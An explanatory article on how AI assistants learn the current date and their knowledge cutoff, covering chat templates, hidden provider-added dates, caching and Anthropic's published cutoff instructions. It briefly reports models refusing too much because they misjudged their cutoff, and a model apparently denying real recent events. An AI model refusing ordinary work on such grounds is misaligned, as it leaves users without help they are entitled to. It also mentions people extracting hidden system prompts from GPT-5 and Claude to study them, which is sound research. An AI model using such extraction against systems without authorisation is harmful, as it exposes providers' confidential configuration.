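# How AI assistants are told the current date and their knowledge cutoff

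## Why a language model has to be told the date

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers that stay the same while people use the model. Today's date changes every midnight, so fixed weights cannot contain it. When an assistant gives the right date, it has usually read it in the date line, a short line of text that software placed before the user's question. A second line, the cutoff line, often states when the model's training data ends.

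### Cutoff, release and present

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text a little better. Post-training is shorter and uses example conversations and human judgements of answers to turn a program that continues any text into an assistant that responds to requests.

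Llama 3.1 is a family of models that Meta lets people download and run themselves. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (the fact sheet that comes with a model), reports that Meta pre-trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, then post-trained them on public instruction datasets and more than 25 million synthetic examples. The pre-training text stops at December 2023, the training cutoff. Meta released the models on July 23, 2024, and the card describes Llama 3.1 as a "static model trained on an offline dataset".

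Developers could keep training a finished model on new text, but they seldom do. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *LLMLagBench*, a test of how recent a model's knowledge is. Continued training is often impractical for large models, and it can damage what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most models therefore keep their original cutoff.

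A model is released some months after its knowledge cutoff. The gap was seven months for Llama 3.1, and *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) gives the same figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had data to October 2023 and was released in May 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) noted that this gap was shrinking, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a cutoff of May 2026, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

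People keep using a model for much longer than that after its release. In June 2026 Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data runs to August 2023, so anyone using it then was relying on knowledge 34 months old. Downloadable models may stay in use even longer, because developers cannot withdraw the copies.

The release date at least limits what the weights can contain, because nobody can train a model on text written after its release. Pęzik and colleagues add that this limit is firm for downloadable models but less dependable for models that people can reach only through a company's servers. The current date has no such limit, and it gets further from the cutoff every day the model is in use.

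### Why the cutoff is a blurred edge

The date on which a model's knowledge ends is harder to pin down than a model card suggests, and three different dates are called the "cutoff". The stated cutoff is the end of the training data according to the developer or the cutoff line. The measured cutoff is the date after which tests show that the model no longer knows about events. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked.

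A model's stated, measured and self-reported knowledge cutoffs can be years apart. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, Pęzik and colleagues list a stated cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023 and a self-reported cutoff of September 2021. They measured the cutoff with 1,713 questions about news events of the past five years, ordered by date, and an algorithm that looks for the point where the scores drop.

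Part of the gap between stated and measured cutoffs probably arises because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If the training data ends in December 2023, a court ruling from December 2021 has had two years to gather commentary, encyclopedia edits and passing mentions, while one from the first week of December 2023 has had only a few weeks. The web also grows, so recent years produce more pages in total than older ones, but the final months before a cutoff are still thinly covered because there has been little time to write about them. A model may therefore handle an event from three years before its cutoff better than one from three months before.

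Direct evidence on this is patchier than the reasoning. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but its reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. In a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the two dates are five months apart for two models and identical for a third, so the period of thinner knowledge before the training cutoff does not seem to have a fixed length.

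*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found a related effect by searching the training data itself. RedPajama, an open training dataset, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it are versions from before 2023, because the web crawls that make up most of the dataset contain many old copies. The model trained on RedPajama best fitted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. Older copies can therefore outweigh a recent snapshot, though this is weaker evidence about news than about pages that people keep revising.

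A cruder count in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result. It measures how often each year follows the word "In" in the pre-training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. One phrase is a narrow sample, but a model that took the most frequent year on this count to be the current one would be wrong by more than a decade.

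### Estimating the present without a date line

A simple calculation with Llama 3.1 illustrates how far after its cutoff a model should place the current date if it has no date line and has to guess. The calculation assumes that people use the model evenly from its release in July 2024 until December 2026 and then stop.

On the first day of use the present lies 7 months after the December 2023 cutoff, and on the last day 36 months after it. With even use, the average gap is

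(7 + 36) / 2 = 21.5 months.

The best single guess is therefore a date almost two years after the cutoff, in about September or October 2025. A model that assumed the present was its cutoff date would be wrong by 21.5 months on average, while one that guessed the midpoint would be wrong by about 7 months on average and 14.5 months at worst. The midpoint guess is much closer, but it is still no use for working out how many days remain before a deadline.

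The result depends more on how long people use the model than on how soon the developer releases it. If the gap before release were 2 months instead of 7, with the same 29 months of use, the average would fall only to 16.5 months. Real use is uneven. If most requests come soon after release, the best guess moves closer to the cutoff, and a long tail of users who never upgrade moves it later.

The model may also be wrong about its cutoff, which the calculation starts from. If the last six months of data are so thin that the model places its cutoff in June 2023, the same calculation gives a date six months too early. Pre-training cannot supply the release date either, because the text ends before the release. At best, a model could learn from text about earlier models that assistants answer questions long after their data ends. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that post-trained models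 tend to name a year close to their cutoff, not a year or two later.

### What the two lines look like

The practical remedy is to put the date in the prompt, which is all the text that the model reads before it writes its answer. A prompt for an assistant normally has several parts, each with a role. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the developer's guide to the format, assigns one role to the user, one to the assistant, one to the results of tools such as a web search, and one to the "system". The system part, or system prompt, comes before the user's first message and carries instructions and background from the developer, the provider or the application. In Meta's simplest example it reads:

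```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 23 July 2024

You are a helpful assistant
```

The top line gives the knowledge cutoff, and the line below it gives the date. After the instruction, a marker opens the user's turn, which contains a question about the capital of France. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts writing. Meta's guide also shows the format for the base model, which has only been through pre-training. That prompt has just a start marker and the user's text, without the cutoff or date line.

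The date line gives the current date, and the cutoff line gives the date the training data ends. Together they show the gap between the two, seven months in Meta's example, which a model needs to treat a question about last week differently from a question about 2019. With only the date line, the model still has to estimate how old its knowledge is, and with only the cutoff line, it has to guess the current date, as described in the previous section.

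A cutoff line can also supply the answer when someone asks a model for its cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B gives December 2023, the date in its standard prompt, while tests by Pęzik and colleagues place the end of its knowledge in March 2023. The model's answer may match the prompt only because the model copied the line.

Neither line changes the weights. The software has to send both again with every conversation, and usually no person types them.

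### When the line is missing, stale or in conflict with training

A developer can remove the date from a model's prompt without meaning to. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the chat templates of six open models. A chat template is code that ships with a model and turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. In two of the templates, those for IBM's Granite and a Mistral model, the date is part of a default system message, so a developer who writes their own system message also removes the date.

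Telling a model its cutoff and the date can greatly affect its answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local wards into others. Without the block in its template that gives the cutoff and the date, Meta's Muse Glimmer answered 9% of one set of questions correctly and gave only the outdated answer to 89%. The test removed both lines together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

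Published templates like these show what text a model should receive, but to find out which date a model assumes without that text, researchers have to ask it. The answer can be misleading if the provider adds the date to the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a request to Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The system prompt was empty and the model had no tools or internet access, yet it answered with the current date, July 10, 2026, because the provider had added it on its own servers. A test of the assumed date is reliable only if the researcher controls the entire prompt, which is easier with a downloaded model.

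A stale date line is a different problem, because the model receives a date and has no particular reason to doubt it. Zahran and colleagues report that Llama 3.1's template uses July 26, 2024 unless the calling software passes in another date, so an installation that doesn't pass one in can be two years behind in 2026. *ViAdminShift* shows that an early date can lead a model to give outdated answers even when it has learned newer facts. Under a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old answer for 6% of a set of absorbed wards. When the system prompt set the date to January 1, 2025, before the reform, every model tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave only the old answer 80 to 100% of the time. Those answers were reasonable for the date supplied, but if that date had been wrong, it would have kept users from getting the newer facts, which were still in the weights.

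The best evidence on stale dates comes from controlled experiments that change only the date. Zahran and colleagues checked that repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between two dates had to come from the date. But researchers can hold everything else fixed only in models they run themselves, and the six in that study are fairly small, from 3 to 24 billion weights.

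A supplied date can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Given the absurd date of July 1, 1963, the small model Llama-3.2-3B began one of its answers by stating that the date was not valid because it came before the birth of the computer. A more awkward case is a correct date well past the cutoff, when everything the model learned points to an earlier year. Experiments can create this conflict, but they show little about how often it affects users. The evidence for that is mostly individual reports. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two from 2025, by the programmer Simon Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as examples of models that refused too much because they had their data cutoff wrong. Such reports show that the problem affects real users but not how often, and outside observers often cannot see the full prompt that the assistant received.

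## How the date gets into the prompt

A user's message passes through several pieces of software before the model reads it, and more than one of them may add a date. The application may put one in its instructions, the company that runs the model may add one on its servers, and the chat template that assembles the final text may insert another. The model may also call a tool that returns the time. Different people control these steps, and the user usually sees none of them.

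### The chat template

When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the template may be the only thing that adds a date to the prompt. The model's developer writes the template, but whoever runs the model can read it, change it, or print the finished prompt to see exactly what text the model receives.

Zahran and colleagues found that all six templates they read print a date. Five take it from the computer's clock each time the software formats a request, so formatting the same conversation on different days produces different prompts. The template for Llama 3.1 prints a fixed date instead. The table shows what each template would print on July 14, 2026 if nobody set the date by hand.

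| Model | Date printed on July 14, 2026 | Where the date comes from | If the developer writes a system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 26 Jul 2024 | Fixed text | The date stays |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 14 Jul 2026 | Clock | The date stays |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 2026-07-14 | Clock | The date stays |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | 14 July 2026 | Clock | The date stays, unless the message contains `/system_override` |
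| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | July 14, 2026 | Clock | The date disappears |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | 2026-07-14 | Clock | The date disappears |

Granite and Mistral put the date in their default system message, so it disappears when a developer's own instructions replace that message. A developer who tested either model before writing any instructions could easily miss the change.

Anyone can read these templates, but people rarely keep the finished prompts. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven software packages and leaderboards that researchers use to test models. None uses a fixed date by default, and only four keep the finished prompt anywhere, mostly in optional logs or temporary storage. They also checked 16 published papers that used a model whose template inserts the current date. Thirteen name the type of graphics processor, but none of the 16 gives the date in its prompts.

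### Llama's stale default

On Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, rstaruch, in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, posted Llama's cutoff line and date line as the software had printed them:

```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 26 Jul 2024
```

The system message in rstaruch's code said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The template had added both lines above that message, and rstaruch asked whether this was intended.

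Llama 3.1's template gives the current date as 26 July 2024 unless the calling software passes in a value named `date_string`. This default is hard-coded and falls three days after Meta released the model, so it was nearly right at first but gets more out of date every day.

Llama 3.2's template has an extra step. If the software passes in no date, the template gets the current one by calling `strftime_now`, a function in Transformers, the Hugging Face software library that runs the template. Older versions of Transformers don't have this function, so the template falls back on July 26, 2024 again. Two people running the same model with the same code on the same day can therefore send it dates years apart if one of them has an older version of Transformers.

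This probably explains a disagreement in rstaruch's discussion. A member of the Meta Llama organisation on the site replied that Llama 3.2 uses the current date unless the developer overrides it. Another user then wrote that it was November and the template was still printing July 26. An old version of Transformers would print that date, though nobody in the discussion confirmed that this was the cause. Zahran and colleagues found the same fallback in the saved prompts of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, where Llama 3.2 received July 26, 2024 as the date in a test that ran on September 27.

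The reply to rstaruch also gave an example of overriding the date by writing a different one into the system message, which looks like a mistake. In rstaruch's output, the template printed its lines above the developer's message without replacing anything, so the prompt would contain two dates, one from the template and one from the developer. Passing in `date_string` avoids this by changing the template's own line.

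*Dating the Model* wrongly describes the Llama 3.1 template as inserting the current date automatically. Zahran and colleagues found that the template's date text is fixed, and the Meta Llama reply also treats the automatic date as new in Llama 3.2. The error doesn't affect the paper's tests of Llama 3.1, because the researchers wrote the date into those prompts themselves.

### Dates that the provider adds

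Most people use models that run on a company's servers. Applications reach those models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer sends a system message and the user's question, and the company turns them into the final prompt. When it does this, it can add text that neither the developer nor the user wrote or can read.

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) showed that OpenAI was supplying the date to GPT-5 through its API. On August 15, 2025, Willison sent the model "current date" through the API, and it answered "2025-08-15". When he added his own system message telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his message had not replaced whatever was supplying the date.

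A test like this is good evidence that a date reached the model, because the weights cannot contain the current date and a guess would rarely be right. But the test does not reveal the wording of the hidden text or what else is in it. To find out, people try to get the model to repeat its instructions. Tommy Hughes extracted a prompt from GPT-5 that began with the current date, described the model as an AI assistant accessed via an API, and set the level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

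Extraction gives more detail than asking for the date but is less reliable, because a model can misquote its instructions or make them up. Willison could not reproduce the full text but found partial support for it. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", an odd word from the extracted prompt, the model replied that its setting was about 3 out of 10. He also found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT earlier. He thought the extracted text was probably accurate and asked OpenAI to document it.

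The same kind of test works on other providers. In *Dating the Model*, a Qwen3 request with an empty system prompt returned the right date. Qwen3's own template contains no date, so a server must have added it. The test cannot show whether OpenRouter or the company running the model did so. The model's reply also described the date as "based on your provided context", which hints that the date was in the prompt.

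OpenAI has since documented part of what Willison asked about. Its prompt caching guide shows a "hidden system message" of OpenAI's own instructions at the start of the prompt, before the developer's tools and instructions. *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's guide for developers moving to that model, tells them to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the reference for time zones). It recommends adding a date only when the application needs another reference point, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect.

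Neither page explains how the date reaches the model. The hidden message is the obvious place for it, and Hughes's extraction supports that, but OpenAI does not say so. The advice also seems to apply only to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*, the guides to the next two generations, do not mention the current date. A developer who deleted the date line for GPT-5.5 and then moved to a newer model has no written assurance that the new model receives the date, and would have to ask it to find out.

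Knowing that a provider adds a date to the prompt is also not enough to predict how the model will use it. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a test that needed a fixed date because its prompt contained search results from a particular day. The model had to choose the next suitable date for an appointment. The developer told four models to behave as though the date was February 6, 2026, then asked each what the date was. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, explaining that the developer's instruction conflicted with the system message and that it had followed the latter. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models from Google answered February 6.

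That was one answer from each model, so it is weak evidence of how often each would do this. Still, it shows that reading the hidden text is not enough to predict which date a model will use. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 come from the same company and got the same instruction, but they used different dates. One possible reason is in a reply to the post, which quotes hidden instructions for GPT-5.2 that tell the model to follow certain defaults "unless user or developer instructions explicitly override them". But the quoted text contains no date, so it does not show that GPT-5.2 had two dates to choose between. The Gemini models' answers mentioned no conflict, which could mean that Google added no date or that the models ignored it. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to switch the hidden date off.

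### The application and its tools

The application is the software the user sees, such as a chat window or a shop's help page. Its developer writes the system prompt and can include a date, normally as a placeholder that the software fills in before it sends the request. The user can read the system prompt only if the developer publishes it or the model repeats it.

Open WebUI, a chat program that people can run on their own servers, does not send the date automatically, according to its *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)* documentation. The model receives a date only if somebody has put a placeholder such as `CURRENT_DATE` in a prompt, which the program replaces with the date in year-month-day form. When a person chats in a browser, the time comes from the browser. When a scheduled task or another program makes the request, the time comes from the server, which may be set to a different time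 zone. The time zone placeholder works only in a browser, so in a scheduled task the model receives the placeholder's name instead of the time zone.

Applications can also put stale dates in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues found that simple-evals, OpenAI's published software for testing models, writes April 1, 2024 into two of its system prompts. If the provider then adds the real date on its server, the model gets both dates, but the person running the test sees only the 2024 one.

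A developer can give the model a tool that returns the current time instead of putting the date in the prompt. A tool is a function that the model can call. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. Open WebUI offers one tool that returns the current time and another that subtracts days, weeks, months or years from it. A model can use these to work out the date of "last Tuesday" and search a user's notes for that day. The second tool cannot add time, so the model has to work out the date of "next Friday" itself from the current date.

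A clock tool returns the current date whenever the model calls it, and the call appears in the conversation log, so it is easier to check than a hidden line in the prompt. But if the model writes a report or books an appointment without calling the tool, and the prompt contains no date, it has to rely on the date it assumes.

### Whose day it is

A provider's server may not have the user's location, and in most of the world the UTC date is wrong for as many hours each day as local time differs from UTC. In Los Angeles in winter, eight hours behind UTC, the UTC date is a day ahead from 4 p.m. until midnight. In Tokyo, nine hours ahead, it is a day behind from midnight until 9 a.m. A template that reads the computer's clock has the same problem if the computer is set to a different time zone from the user's.

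A developer can add the user's local date to the prompt, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.5, but this may not always work. In August 2026, a developer reported a failure on OpenAI's forum in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. The system message gave the local date and time in Bogotá, five hours behind UTC, as Thursday, August 13, 10:39 p.m. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered that it was Thursday. When the developer sent the same request with OpenAI's web search tool attached, the model answered that it was Friday, August 14, even though it had not searched for anything.

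Attaching the tool increased the request from 61 tokens to 4,497, which suggests that the added text included another date. When the developer asked whether the prompt contained any other statement about the date, the model quoted one giving Friday, August 14. The developer tried marking the local date as authoritative, repeating it after the question, adding the time zone to the date line and telling the search tool the user's time zone. None of these changed the answer.

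This is one developer's report about one model, and OpenAI had not confirmed it. The model's quotation could be unreliable, like any extracted prompt. The comparison is stronger evidence, because the two requests differed only in the tool and the wrong answer was exactly the UTC date. The developer also reported that users had seen the next day's date in plan titles and reminder confirmations while their own devices had the right time. A test at midday in Bogotá would not have shown the error, because the local and UTC dates are the same at that hour.

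### Why the position of the date affects the price

Where the date goes in a prompt can make a large difference to the cost because of prompt caching. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, and those results depend on all the tokens before it. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results for that part and calculate only the rest. If one token near the beginning changes, the provider has to process everything after it again.

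OpenAI's prices show how much is at stake. For GPT-5.6 and later models, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price of reading it, and reusing it costs 0.1 times the normal price on most of them. If ten requests share the same long instructions, the total for those instructions is

1.25 + (9 × 0.1) = 2.15

times the price of reading them once, compared with 10 times without caching. Now suppose the instructions begin with the time to the second. No request matches an earlier one, and if the provider stores each version anyway, the total is 10 × 1.25 = 12.5. A few characters at the top of the prompt have made the instructions almost six times as expensive.

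A date without a time interferes much less with reusing stored text, because it changes only at midnight. A busy application would have to store its instructions again once a day, which adds little expense when thousands of requests reuse them. If OpenAI's hidden message contains the date, every developer's stored text should stop matching at midnight UTC, because the hidden message comes first and the whole beginning of the prompt has to match.

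OpenAI recommends that developers who add their own timestamps put them at the end of the instructions or in a later message. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, in a copy from October 2025, similarly tells developers to put unchanging content first. Anthropic stores tools first, then the system prompt, then messages, so if a changing timestamp came at the start of the system prompt, the stored tool definitions could be reused but the rest couldn't.

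Llama's template prints the date above the developer's own instructions, the opposite of what both companies recommend. In rstaruch's discussion, one user whose platform stores processed prompts complained about this. They wanted the same input to give the same prompt every time, and the template was adding text the developer had not written.

### Conversations that outlast their date

The date line is correct when a conversation starts but can become outdated if the conversation stays open. If someone starts planning a trip on Monday and comes back on Thursday, a date line from Monday makes any answer about "today" or "this weekend" unreliable. An agent that works on a task for days without a break has the same problem.

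One fix is to update the line at the top. A template that reads the clock does this automatically, because the software rebuilds the whole prompt for each new message. But the prompt then no longer matches the stored text, so the provider has to process the entire conversation again, and by Thursday that may be far longer than the instructions were. Updating the line also changes the meaning of earlier messages. Suppose a user writes "remind me tomorrow" at 11:50 p.m. on Monday and sends another message at 12:10 a.m. The line at the top now gives Tuesday's date, and nothing in the prompt shows that the user wrote "tomorrow" on Monday. A model that relies on that line would set the reminder for Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

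Adding the new date at the end of the conversation avoids both problems. OpenAI's general advice to developers is to add new messages and leave earlier ones unchanged, so that the stored text stays usable. The agent program OpenClaw puts only the user's time zone in the system prompt and marks each incoming message with the date and time to the minute, according to OpenSkyNet's *Date and Time*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation. The timestamps make it clear which day "tomorrow" refers to, and the beginning of the prompt never changes. The model can also get the current time from a tool. The timestamps add a few tokens to each message, and they can still get lost if the software replaces old messages with a summary to save space.

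From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API puts a request's top-level instructions after the conversation, so changing them does not affect the stored text before them. These instructions apply only to the current request, even when the developer continues from a previous response. A developer could put the user's local date there and update it with each request without leaving old dates in the conversation. OpenAI charges full price for those tokens on every request, but a date line has only about a dozen of them.

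## What system prompts say about the knowledge cutoff and later events

The date line and the cutoff line don't specify what a model should do when a user asks about something that happened after its training data ended. Some developers leave that to post-training, while others write instructions into the system prompt. Those instructions show which mistakes the developers were trying to prevent.

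Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, considers this unusual among the large AI companies. The prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, not to Claude accessed through the API. Anthropic translates the pages around the prompts but leaves the prompts in English, so some of the titles are in other languages.

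### The "highly informed individual"

Claude Haiku 3's single-paragraph prompt of July 12, 2024 gives the current date and lists August 2023 as the last update of Claude's knowledge. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) instructs Claude to answer questions about events before and after August 2023 as a "highly informed individual" from that month would when speaking to someone from the current date.

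Suppose a British user asked Haiku 3 on July 12, 2024 who had won the general election eight days earlier. A well-informed person from August 2023 would know that Rishi Sunak was prime minister, that an election was due by January 2025 and that Labour was ahead in the polls. They could not know that Labour had won, but they would know that eleven months had passed, so they would have no reason to deny that an election had taken place. A good answer would describe the situation in August 2023 and admit to not knowing the result.

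The instruction is harder to follow if the user asks who the prime minister is, because the question doesn't mention a later event and the model can supply a name from its training data. To answer well, it has to calculate the time since its cutoff, infer that the government could have changed in those eleven months, and warn that the name may be out of date.

The comparison with a person is also imperfect. Someone from August 2023 would remember their last day there, but a model's knowledge thins out over the final months before its cutoff, so it can't determine the cutoff from its training alone and has to rely on the date in the prompt. If that date is wrong, the comparison is with a person from the wrong month.

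### How Anthropic extended the instruction

The Haiku 3 wording doesn't cover what Claude should do when users bring up recent news themselves, but a later Claude prompt, with a cutoff of April 2024, does. *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, a post on the forum of the chatbot-building service Pickaxe, reproduces this prompt as a user extracted it from Claude. The prompt keeps the comparison to a highly informed individual and adds that Claude never claims or implies that later events "are unverified or rumors" or only allegedly happened. Claude had probably been doing this because it didn't know about the events.

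Willison (2024) made the same kind of inference when he wrote that parts of Anthropic's prompts "clearly hint at annoying behavior" that the company had tried to correct. The inference is usually fair, because few people would forbid a mistake they had never seen. But readers can't tell from a prompt alone how often the mistake happened or whether the rule reduced it.

By May 2025 the wording had changed in two ways. *An In-Depth Look at Claude's System Prompt* (dzlab, 2025) quotes a version that gives the end of October 2024 as Claude's "reliable knowledge cutoff date", after which it cannot answer questions reliably. That version also has the imagined person answer "all questions", whereas Haiku 3's prompt mentioned only questions about events. The broader wording covers things like prices and software versions, whose changes people don't usually think of as events.

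The cutoff paragraph in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt of February 5, 2026 runs to about 250 words. In Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), Claude's response depends on what the user brings up:

- If the user asks about or mentions something that may have happened after the cutoff, Claude often "can't know either way" and explains this.
- If the user asks about current news, such as who holds an office, Claude gives the latest information it has, warns that it may be out of date and points to web search.
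- If the user makes a claim about something after the cutoff, Claude avoids both agreeing and disagreeing.

The rule about claims goes further than the one in the April 2024 prompt, which forbade only expressing doubt about them. An assistant that never calls news a rumour can still accept an invented story, because it can't easily tell a false recent report from a true one. Anthropic's stated reason is that Claude can't check such claims when the search tool is off. Claude is also told not to remind users of its cutoff unless it is relevant to their message.

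The first prompt for Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), has essentially the same rules in about 140 words, and the highly informed individual is now from May 2026. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 the shorter text too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) adds rules that go beyond dates. Claude has to admit when it can't verify a web address, a figure or a name, and it should not guess one it has no real basis for. Opus 5's prompt of November 9, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lacks these rules, so the wording differs between models.

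The table compares six published prompts. The gap is the time from the cutoff in the prompt to the date of the prompt.

| Model | Date of prompt | Cutoff in prompt | Gap | Separate date line | Recent event written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | July 12, 2024 | August 2023 | About 11 months | Yes | None |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | End of May 2025 | About 8 months | No | US election and president |
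| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | About 6.5 months | No | None |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | End of January 2026 | About 2.5 months | No | None |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | End of May 2026 | About 2 months | No | Suspension of two Claude models |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | End of June 2026 | About 2 months | No | None |

A model released soon after its knowledge cutoff has fewer later events to get wrong at first, but the gap between its cutoff and the current date grows as people keep using it. By November 9, 2026, Opus 4.6 was more than 17 months past its stated cutoff.

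Newer prompts also account for the fact that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier reply may come from a model with a different cutoff. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that such a reply may still be accurate. Without this note, a model might take the earlier cutoff for its own mistake and apologise.

### The date line and web search

In 2025, Anthropic's prompts gave the date in its own sentence near the top. It is the second sentence of the prompts for Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic, *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, *System prompts*). The 2026 prompts in the table give the date only in the cutoff paragraph, where "talking to someone from" is followed by a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the placeholder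 only once in Fable 5.1's prompt and noted that its position, a few lines from the end, makes sense for prompt caching.

After the change, the prompt no longer states the date directly. It describes how an imagined person would talk to someone from that date, and the model has to infer that the user is from that date. A capable model can probably do this easily, but anyone who copies the prompt for their own application and deletes the cutoff paragraph will also delete the date.

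Anthropic has also rewritten its introduction to the archive. In a copy from late October 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of the up-to-date information the prompt provides. A copy from late November gives Anthropic's current models and products instead. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has removed the date from its prompts, because the prompts of November 9 still contain the date placeholder.

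The newer introduction adds that, for current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. A model that can search needs a rule about when to search first, so this probably explains why the published cutoff paragraphs tell Claude to point users to web search but contain no such rule.

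Willison had seen signs of this in September 2026. When he asked Fable 5.1 about rules he couldn't find in the published prompt, it replied that further blocks, including guidelines for web search, followed the core prompt. Models can describe their own prompts incorrectly, but Anthropic's later introduction is consistent with this reply.

### Facts that Anthropic adds by hand

When a model keeps getting a particular fact wrong, the developer can write that fact into the prompt. For example, Opus 4.6's prompt states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the November 2024 election, took office on January 20, 2025, and is the current president. Anthropic asks Claude to mention this only when it is relevant.

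According to Willison, Opus 4.6 would otherwise have denied that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. The training data presumably contained years of articles rejecting that claim and much less about his 2024 win, so a true statement that he had won would look like the familiar false one.

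The note's timing is odd, though, because Opus 4.6's stated cutoff is more than four months after the inauguration, so its training data should have shown who was president. Perhaps the recent articles were too few to outweigh the older ones. Anthropic may also have carried the note over from an earlier model's prompt. The note would have been far more useful for a model with the October 2024 cutoff that dzlab describes, which fell days before the election.

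Opus 4.7's prompt has no such note, and Willison attributes this to the model's later cutoff of January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is about two months later than Opus 4.6's, offers some support for his explanation. Its prompt also lacks the note, though Anthropic published it only 12 days after Opus 4.6's. The removal shows that Anthropic no longer thought the note necessary, but not how often Opus 4.6 made the mistake or whether the note stopped it.

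Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) still included the note on November 9, 2026, although Anthropic had shortened the instructions around it. The note covers only the US presidency. The cutoff paragraph doesn't mention Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in March 2025, also shortly before the model's cutoff. The note also calls Trump the "current" president without giving a date to recheck this, so someone will have to edit or remove it if people are still using Opus 4.6 when he leaves office.

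Opus 5's prompt has a note about an event that did come after the model's cutoff. It is more careful than the presidency note because it separates what the model learned in training from information added later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The note gives these dates and links to Anthropic's statement. It also says that Claude knows about these events only from the note and should not deny the suspension, and that things may have changed since.

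Anthropic did not add the suspension note to Opus 4.6's prompt, although that model's knowledge ends a year earlier. One possible reason is that when Fable 5's safeguards block a query, Anthropic's software passes it to Opus 5, whose prompt includes an explanation for confused users. Opus 5 is therefore more likely to get questions about what happened to Fable. If this is the reason, a missing note doesn't mean that the model knows the fact.

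The most routine additions are lists of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.6's training ended long before Fable 5.2 existed, but its prompt of November 9, 2026 lists Fable 5.2 among the newest Claude models. The version from ten days earlier listed Fable 5.1. Someone has to keep these lists up to date, like any fact a developer writes into a prompt.

### Why a developer might state an early cutoff

Opus 4.6's system prompt gives May 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but Anthropic trained the model on data up to August 2025. May 2025 is the reliable knowledge cutoff, the earlier of the two dates that Anthropic publishes for the model. For Opus 4.7, both dates are in January 2026, and Willison found that the documentation for Fable 5.1 lists June 2026 for both.

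The stated cutoff affects how a model should treat events it doesn't remember. It may reasonably conclude that such an event never happened if the reported date is before the cutoff, but it should conclude that it can't know if the date is after the cutoff. Stating a cutoff that is too late therefore encourages the model to deny real events that its training data barely covered.

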